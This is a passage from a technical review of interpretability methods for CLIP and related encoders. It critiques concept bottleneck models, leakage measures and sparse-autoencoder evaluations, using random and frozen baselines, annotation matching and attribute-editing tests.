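Both versions give CLIP's exact scores, and both explanations are faithful in the sense that their terms add up to those scores. But hooves account for half of the zebra's score in one explanation and none of it in the other. With 4,751 concepts and RN50's 1,024 dimensions, there are far more ways to change the explanation without changing the scores, and allowing small reconstruction errors adds still more.

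Only the matching loss ties a column to its name. When Ozdemir and colleagues raised λ to 100, which makes that loss relatively weak, the harmonic mean on ImageNet-100 was 0.692, about the same as CLIP's 0.693, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top activations. Training with the reconstruction loss alone also gave a harmonic mean of 0.693. High accuracy therefore can't show that the columns represent the concepts they are named after.

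At the opposite extreme, with A left at Φ, every column is exactly the embedding of its name. Accuracy was then 1.3% on seen classes and zero on unseen ones. With 80 seen classes, a classifier that gave every image the same seen label would do about as well. EZPC can therefore classify only after training has moved the columns away from their names. The untrained columns probably fail because concept embeddings all point in roughly similar directions, and adding up thousands of them magnifies what they have in common.

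The average cosine similarity between a learned column and its own concept's embedding was 0.65, which Ozdemir and colleagues describe as preserving the meaning. But the average similarity between the embeddings of two different concepts was 0.69. On average, the learned "stripes" column is therefore less similar to the embedding of "stripes" than another concept's embedding is. The columns could still be distinctive after subtracting what all the concepts share. A better check would be to count how often a learned column is closer to its own name than to any other name on the list.

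Results with smaller vocabularies fit this geometric account. With 250 randomly chosen concepts, EZPC agreed with CLIP on 69% of ImageNet-100 images, because 250 columns can't span 1,024 dimensions. Agreement rose to 89% with 1,000 concepts, but only to 93% with all 4,751.

Ozdemir and colleagues present a removal test as causal evidence. When they deleted the ten largest concept terms for each of 5,000 images, the label changed for 16.9% of the images, compared with 1.4% when they deleted ten random terms. This shows that the ranking identifies terms that matter to EZPC's score. But the program subtracts the terms from a finished sum, so removing the largest ones must lower the score most, whatever their names. A rotated version of A with meaningless columns could pass the same test. The test also leaves the image and CLIP's embedding unchanged, so it can't show that CLIP itself uses these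 concepts.

The test also showed that a top-ten list covers little of the score. The ten largest concepts contributed a total of 0.23 on average, but an average of 490 concepts per image contributed more than 0.01 each, or at least 4.9 together. The top ten therefore account for less than 5% of the positive contributions, on average. Removing them left 83% of the labels unchanged.

### Two concept layers with their own labels

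Shi and colleagues' multimodal concept bottleneck model, from June 2026, puts more constraints on what its concepts mean. It adds a concept layer to each of CLIP's image and text encoders and trains both layers on concept labels. The image labels come from OWLv2, an object detector that checks for each concept in the picture. The text labels come from a sentence model that measures how closely a class name and a concept are related. A separate loss is for correct classification and has a weight of 0.2, while the concept labels have a weight of 0.8.

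If a and b are the concept activations of the image and the text, the model first sets all negative values to zero. EZPC keeps them, so a concept with −0.3 for the image and −0.4 for the class name adds 0.12 to the score, as if both had it. The new model then computes

score = s × (sum of the n largest products aⱼbⱼ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where s is a learned scale factor. With n = 5, the five concepts in an explanation account for the whole score.

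Removal tests give much clearer results with this limit. On ImageNet, a model trained on the dataset's labels scored 81.7%. Keeping only the top three concepts for each prediction gave 79.2%, while keeping three random contributing concepts gave 54.9%. Removing the top three reduced accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 47.8% after removing three random ones. A short list of concepts now contains most of what determined the label, although these tests still concern the model's own concept scores.

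The zero-shot version is less readable. Shi and colleagues trained it on 12 million web images with captions, using SpLiCE's vocabulary of 15,000 concepts, and it adds up all the positive products instead of five. It also loses more accuracy than EZPC does:

| Dataset | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Multimodal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| CUB | 62.3% | 36.3% |
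| Food101 | 92.9% | 84.3% |
| Pets | 93.5% | 76.6% |
| Textures | 55.3% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet | 75.3% | 66.1% |

The worst results are for bird species and pet breeds. Shi and colleagues suggest that the general vocabulary lacks some attributes that distinguish birds. CLIP's embedding may represent the shape of a wing bar, but the classifier can't use it if no concept in the vocabulary describes it. EZPC avoids most of this loss because its columns can encode information CLIP uses even when it doesn't match the concepts they are named after.

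Readable concepts can make errors easier to trace. The trained ImageNet model sometimes classified a barber chair as a "barbershop" because the concept "a customer" counted more toward "barbershop". The sentence model had scored "a customer" as closer to "barbershop" (0.36) than to "barber chair" (0.31), and the classifier had learned that difference. In a sample of 100 images, setting the two activations equal corrected five predictions and made two correct ones wrong.

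A larger experiment raised the activations of all the concepts the detector had found in each test image. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. When the researchers shuffled which concepts they raised, accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB, which they take as evidence that the concepts' meanings matter. But to build the training labels, the detector searched each image only for concepts listed for its true class. If the test labels were made the same way, they strongly hint at the right answer, and shuffling removes that hint as well as the concepts' meanings.

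The detector's labels have other faults. People judged 90.7% of its positive labels correct in a sample, but training treated every concept the detector hadn't searched for as absent. In a sample of those concepts with high activations, 72.9% were in the picture. The detector is also poor at relations. If a picture shows a dog jumping to catch a frisbee, the detector will usually also accept "dog resting beside a frisbee". It accepted the wrong phrase 97% of the time across 236 pairs of this kind, so a concept layer trained on its labels has little chance of learning the difference.

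## How can one test whether a concept label is right?

A score named "stripes" should be high for striped things and low for everything else. One can test this directly by comparing the score with labels from people, but few datasets have labels for concepts. Researchers have therefore often tested concept scores indirectly, by checking whether a model can still classify images accurately from them.

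### Accurate classification from random concepts

A concept bottleneck model's accuracy is almost no evidence that its concept names are right. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models with a frozen encoder and a trained final classifier. They replaced the concept layer with random directions, which don't represent any concept, and the classifier still worked.

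Their derivation for the linear case explains why:

1. Suppose the embeddings have d numbers but vary in only m dimensions. Each embedding is then a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed table.
2. The concept layer multiplies the embedding by a random table P with one row for each of K concepts. The concept scores are c = Pa = PUz.
3. If K is at least m, it is practically certain that the multiplication by PU can be undone. The result is z = (PU)⁺c, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, the standard way to solve such a set of equations.
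4. Multiplying z by U gives back the original embedding, and the original classifier's weights W then give the original class scores.

In a single formula,

class scores = W U (PU)⁺ c

Everything in front of c is one table of weights, which is exactly what a linear classifier learns.

Take the photograph with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the "zebra" weights (0.8, 0.6), which give a score of 0.96. Pick two random directions, (1, 2) and (3, −1), and name them "stripes" and "hooves":

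- "Stripes": 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2
- "Hooves": 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0

A classifier that gives "stripes" a weight of 2.6/7 and "hooves" a weight of 1/7 gets 0.82 + 0.14 = 0.96. It also reproduces the original zebra score for every other photograph. Its explanation, that the animal is a zebra mainly because of its stripes, is meaningless even though it sounds right.

Real embeddings don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. For curved sets, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known theorem about random projections, under which the number of random concepts needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. Recovering the embedding may then require a non-linear classifier.

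They tested the idea on CIFAR-100 with the RN50 version of CLIP. They kept the random directions fixed and trained only a linear classifier, with a penalty that favours few concepts. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models whose concepts came from Broden (a collection of images with labelled concepts), ConceptNet or GPT-3 did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions. The pattern was similar on three other datasets. A linear decoder also rebuilt the embeddings from the random scores more accurately as the number of concepts grew, as the derivation predicts.

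High accuracy shows that the concept scores retain enough information to separate the classes. EZPC has no trained last layer, but it has a version of the same problem, because rotations changed its explanations without changing its scores.

### Leakage

An accurate concept score can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as class information that passes through the concept layer but is absent from the concept labels.

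Suppose a dataset contains zebras, tigers, otters and bears, and the "stripes" score is always 0.9 for zebras, 0.7 for tigers, 0.2 for otters and 0.1 for bears. A cutoff of 0.5 correctly separates the striped animals from the others. But the exact score also identifies the species, so a classifier can tell zebras from tigers by "stripes" alone. If a user sees 0.7 for a striped tiger and corrects it to 0.9, the classifier's prediction changes to "zebra". Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that correcting concepts can worsen a model's predictions when its concept scores leak extra information in this way.

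They measure the leakage of concept i about the class with

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the true label and y the class. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the class. With four equally common animals, H(y) is 2. The true stripes label gives 1 bit, because it narrows four animals down to two, and the leaky score gives 2. The leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A similar formula measures leakage between concepts, as when the "stripes" score carries more information about hooves than the true stripes label does.

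Moreau and colleagues applied both measures to a CLIP-based bottleneck model that sorts news items by their photograph and abstract. The model was 98.1% accurate with the bottleneck and 98.5% without it. Concepts that the model predicted poorly leaked more information about the class, and this leakage tended to accompany leakage between concepts. Adding a leakage penalty to the training loss and using a more flexible last layer gave the best trade-off among the methods they compared. But their "true" concept values were similarity scores from CLIP and a text model, so a bottleneck that copied those scores perfectly would show no leakage even if the scores were wrong.

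Another test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the picture or its class, so a model that classifies through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that its own design passed, as did a "hard" bottleneck, which gives the classifier only yes-or-no concept values. A third design scored slightly above chance, with 5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. The label-free bottleneck (LF-CBM), which learns its concepts from CLIP's similarity scores, was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with real ones.

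A design that fails this test can classify without meaningful concepts. The concept names may still be wrong in a design that passes, because if hooves were always labeled as claws and claws as hooves, the labels would still help predict the class.

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a system that detects pain in sheep from their faces. In six of 12 test images, the system labelled the nose "extended-V" when annotators had marked it "shallow-U". It classified all six images as pain-free, and the wrong nose shape contributed between 0.25 and 0.37 towards that answer. The score apparently reflected some other cue that goes with healthy sheep. The paper attributes the error to a shortage of examples, because few animals in such collections are severely affected.

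### A dataset with known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the concepts directly using Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects such as a red striped square. Shape, colour and texture determine the class, so the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes is known. They applied that rule to each model's concept scores and compared the result with that of the model's own trained classifier. Random guessing would be right 1 time in 36, or about 3%.

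| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts correct on the task | Trained classifier | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Correct labels, several objects of which at least one has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Correct labels, unlike pictures such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
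| Same kind of pictures, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Same kind of pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Same kind of pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Same kind of pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is nearly perfect in every row, so its results don't show the differences in the last column. With concepts from dissimilar pictures, the true rule gets 21%. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts written descriptions, it gets 4%, barely above chance. In both cases, the trained classifier must be using the scores in a way that doesn't match their names.

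Concept accuracy can also mislead. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. If a picture has three of ten possible concepts, a program that always answers "absent" is right 70% of the time, but its answers are useless for identifying the object. Conversely, in the second row, only 70% of the concepts were correct, but the true rule reached 99%, presumably because the scores ranked the concepts correctly and only the cutoff was wrong.

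The true-rule test also separates leakage from wrong concepts. The model in the first row got every concept right but still leaked by one published measure (0.56, where zero means no leakage), though a second measure was close to zero (0.004).

These figures are weak evidence of how often such failures happen with photographs. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, which differ from flat shapes on a white background, and the encoder was a small network rather than CLIP. The test also works only where someone knows the true rule.

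### Concepts learned from unlike pictures

The 21% result is an example of covariate shift. The meaning of "striped" stays the same, but the pictures used to learn the concept look different from the pictures in the task. A direction that separates striped from plain wallpaper may do poorly at separating zebras from horses.

Schmalwasser and colleagues use a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

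error on the task ≤ error on the teaching pictures + ½ × divergence + other terms

They treat the other terms as constant or negligible. To estimate the divergence, they train a second classifier to predict from a picture's embedding which of the two sets the picture belongs to. If its error rate is ε, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2ε). This ranges from 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) to 2 when it is always right (ε = 0).

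On Elements, this estimate had a correlation of over 0.9 with the concepts' actual extra error on new pictures. It needs no concept labels for the task, so anyone who borrows concepts from another dataset could calculate it. However, it can only detect a shift in the pictures, so a divergence of zero would not show that the original labels were right.

### Random and systematic label errors

With a quarter of its training labels wrong at random, the model in the fifth row still got 98% of concepts right. The reason is that random errors favour no particular visual feature. Write c̃ for the label that the model learned from, c for the true one and f(x) for the embedding. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the learned concept is as good as one learned from true labels if

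average of (c̃ − c) × fⱼ(x) = 0 for every feature j

So the labels may be wrong as long as the errors are unrelated to the features.

One example is a detector that reports "boat" whenever it finds water. Suppose we fit a linear score to the labels for four equally common kinds of picture, using one feature for boats and one for water. In the "random errors" column, a quarter of the labels are flipped regardless of the picture.

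| Picture | True label | Score learned with random errors | Detector's label | Score learned from detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Boat on land | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Water without a boat | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Random errors pull the scores towards the middle, so they don't quite satisfy the condition above. But they shrink the boat feature's weight without moving any of it to water, so boats still score higher than everything else and water has no effect. The detector's errors give water the same weight as boats, so an empty lake scores as high as a boat on land. More training pictures of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

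On Elements, Grounding DINO's errors were clearly correlated with particular features of the encoder. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest choosing between sources of labels by their average correlation, but this ranked three sources in reverse order of accuracy. The average was lowest, and therefore best, for Grounding DINO (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). When the true rule was applied to each source's concepts, accuracy was 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3. The correlation doesn't measure how large the errors are, and averaging over concepts can hide a few that fail completely. Calculating it also requires true concept labels, which could be used to check the concepts directly.

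### Matching learned features to annotations

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without concept labels, so it needs different tests from a bottleneck with labelled concepts. For bottlenecks with labelled concepts, *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measures purity, leakage and grounding in the right part of the image. For those without, it measures, for example, whether a feature responds to several unrelated kinds of image.

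Klotz and colleagues went back to human labels. They used photographs whose contents people had already annotated, the birds of CUB and the everyday scenes of COCO, and checked whether any of an autoencoder's features switched on for the same images as a given label. Their measure of agreement is

F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts images with both the attribute and the feature, FP those with only the feature and FN those with only the attribute. A perfect match scores 1.

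Because one concept can split into several features, the program matches each attribute to a small group of features. Suppose birds 1 to 4 have striped bellies. Feature A is active for birds 1, 2 and 3, feature B for birds 1 and 2, and feature C for birds 4 and 5. On their own, they score 0.86, 0.67 and 0.33. The program picks A first and removes the birds that A explains. Only bird 4 is left, so C now fits better than B. Together, A and C cover birds 1 to 5 and score 0.89, whereas adding B to A would have left the score at 0.86. The program stops when another feature no longer raises the score. In the main experiments, a group had at most three features.

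Groups of features matched the annotations better than single features did for every type of autoencoder. But the groups still scored well below linear probes trained on the original embeddings, so the autoencoders' features expose only part of the attribute information in CLIP's embeddings.

A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain an accidental match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

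Matching depends entirely on the annotations. A feature for something that nobody annotated gets no credit. A feature for branches may match the label "perching" because branches and perching birds occur together, and further matching on the same photographs would not reveal the mistake.

### Editing one attribute

To separate such pairs, Klotz and colleagues had an image generator, Flux2, change one thing in a photograph. In the bird set, for example, a solid breast becomes spotted, while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In the COCO set, the generator removes every instance of one object, such as an umbrella. An automatic classifier checked the edits, and people then removed the failed ones.

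The test uses the groups found by matching. A group counts as active if at least one of its features is. For each edit, the program records whether the group for the new attribute switches on and whether the group for the old one switches off. The score is

(average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" group switches off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. The maximum score is 2 for birds and 1 for COCO, where objects only disappear.

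A feature for branches would fail this test, because the branches are still there after the edit. Features matched to unedited attributes mostly did not change, which suggests that the edits were reasonably clean. But a generator can leave traces that people overlook, and a feature might respond to those. The test also shows only how the picture affects the feature. An ablation is needed to test whether CLIP's label for the bird depends on that feature.

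### Trained and untrained autoencoders

An untrained autoencoder has learned nothing, so a useful measure of interpretability should give it a low score. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders for CLIP with an untrained one and with random activations. For the untrained autoencoder and the random activations, their matching score was clearly lower and their editing score was almost zero.

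Three existing measures did worse. The image-similarity score of Pach and colleagues hardly changed on either dataset. FMS, which trains a predictor to relate features to attributes, had the same problem on birds but not on COCO. CKNNA measures whether images keep the same neighbours after going through the autoencoder, and it scored the untrained autoencoder higher than the trained ones. This is less surprising given that random projections tend to preserve distances. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the first two measures were designed for single features and that averaging them over a whole autoencoder is their own extension.

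They also varied the dictionary size from 128 to 4,096 features. On birds, the matching score peaked at 512 features for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka, and the editing score followed a similar pattern. TopK's matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, but its editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the matching score rose with dictionary size and levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that, the editing score declined for TopK and BatchTopK, and for JumpReLU at the largest size. Matryoshka improved up to 2,048 features but scored lower overall.

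A large dictionary can therefore score higher on annotated photographs even though its features respond less reliably to the attributes. Across all the autoencoders, matching and editing scores rose together on birds, but on COCO they were nearly uncorrelated for groups of features and negatively correlated for single features.

### Automated interpretability scores

Annotations are expensive, so researchers who study language models often have a language model judge the features. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this method to images in September 2026. After a language model proposes a concept for a feature, it reads the captions of ten other images, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random. It then predicts how active the feature is in each part of each image, using only the proposed concept and the captions. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted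 and actual activations.

One feature, described as "green vegetation" with a focus on leaves, grass and plants, scored 0.76. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the scores depend on what the captions contain.

People also did the same task. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers for two features, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water.

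| Feature | Language model | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Across 14 images, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants' scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be anything from weak to very strong. Both features were among the most active in their autoencoder and had easily recognisable subjects. The study is therefore some evidence that the score tracks human judgement for clear features, but it didn't test obscure ones, where a judge would be most useful.

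Chiaburu and colleagues then compared the automated score with six standard measures across 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset. Every autoencoder reconstructed its embeddings well, explaining at least 89% of the variation, but the average automated scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign to the one theory predicts. For example, sparser autoencoders had more nearly duplicate directions, when theory predicts fewer. The automated score was not clearly correlated with the image-similarity score of Pach and colleagues. For DINOv2's final embeddings of birds, the autoencoder did better than the raw coordinates on the automated score (0.35 against 0.28) but worse on the similarity score (0.050 against 0.060).

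Part of this disagreement may come from the formula. This study's version of the similarity score divides by the number of all image pairs, including those that don't activate the feature. If a feature is fully active for 10 of 100 images, only 90 of 9,900 ordered pairs count, so it can score at most 0.009 even if the ten images are identical. The score therefore partly reflects how often a feature is active. The 27 combinations also share three types of autoencoder, so they are not 27 independent tests.

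A low automated score is also hard to interpret, because the captioner may omit the relevant detail or the language model may describe it badly. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) object that the whole approach confuses the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the feature. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that this objection applies to their own score.

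### Random baselines

Good scores have a problem too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well an autoencoder would do if part of it stayed random. They worked mainly with language models and built three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay random, and training adjusts only when each feature is active.
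- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what activates each feature, and training adjusts the thresholds and directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, using the better-performing choice of random start for each version:

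| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 85% | 79% | 57% | 48% |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept with one feature (chance is 50%) | 72% | 66% | 69% | 64% |
| Score for editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored close on automated interpretability, at 0.88 against 0.90. This score measures how accurately a language model can pick out the passages that activate a feature, given a description of that feature.

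So a feature can pass the usual tests even if training could barely change its direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will align with almost any concept by chance. They also calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching a given concept exactly.

The soft-frozen autoencoder can still learn a good deal about concepts, even though its directions are hardly allowed to move from their starting points. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept's direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen autoencoder's strong results are therefore weaker evidence against the tests than they appear. The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls, although one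 half of each is still trained, and the gaps there are larger, at least for reconstruction and editing. Over all the comparisons, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 30 of 30 for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders more directly, using artificial data. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

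In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The features got automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, so a high score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for language-model autoencoders. He checked how much each measure varies when rerun on the same autoencoder, whether it agrees with the truth on artificial data, and whether it distinguishes early from late stages of training. Two measures failed more than one check, and he advises against using them. The rest were noisier than researchers had assumed.

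### Replies from the defenders

In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a participant relays replies to Heap and colleagues from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accept the results but attribute part of them to the automated scoring. The participant adds that autoencoders may learn features of the data rather than of the model. That seems plausible, because a random network still gives similar inputs similar activations, and an autoencoder can pick up the resulting clusters. If so, the features may be readable but are poor evidence of how the model works.

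Another defence is that features carry meaning in groups, so they shouldn't be tested individually. Korznikov and colleagues answer that people label and steer features one by one. When they also tested concept detection with five features at a time, the best frozen version was still only 3–8% behind the trained autoencoder. But in three of the four comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, the trained autoencoder's lead was larger with five features than with one, which slightly supports this defence.

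Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on autoencoders. They propose the frozen versions as a minimum standard that a new design should clearly beat.

For CLIP, the evidence from random baselines is limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared images that activate features of trained and random autoencoders in four of its layers, but did not score them. Some trained features looked clearer in two layers, while many were ambiguous in the other two. The tests of Klotz and colleagues distinguish trained from untrained autoencoders on CLIP, but haven't been tried on a harder control, an autoencoder with random directions and a trained encoder, which could learn to activate its features on the right images.
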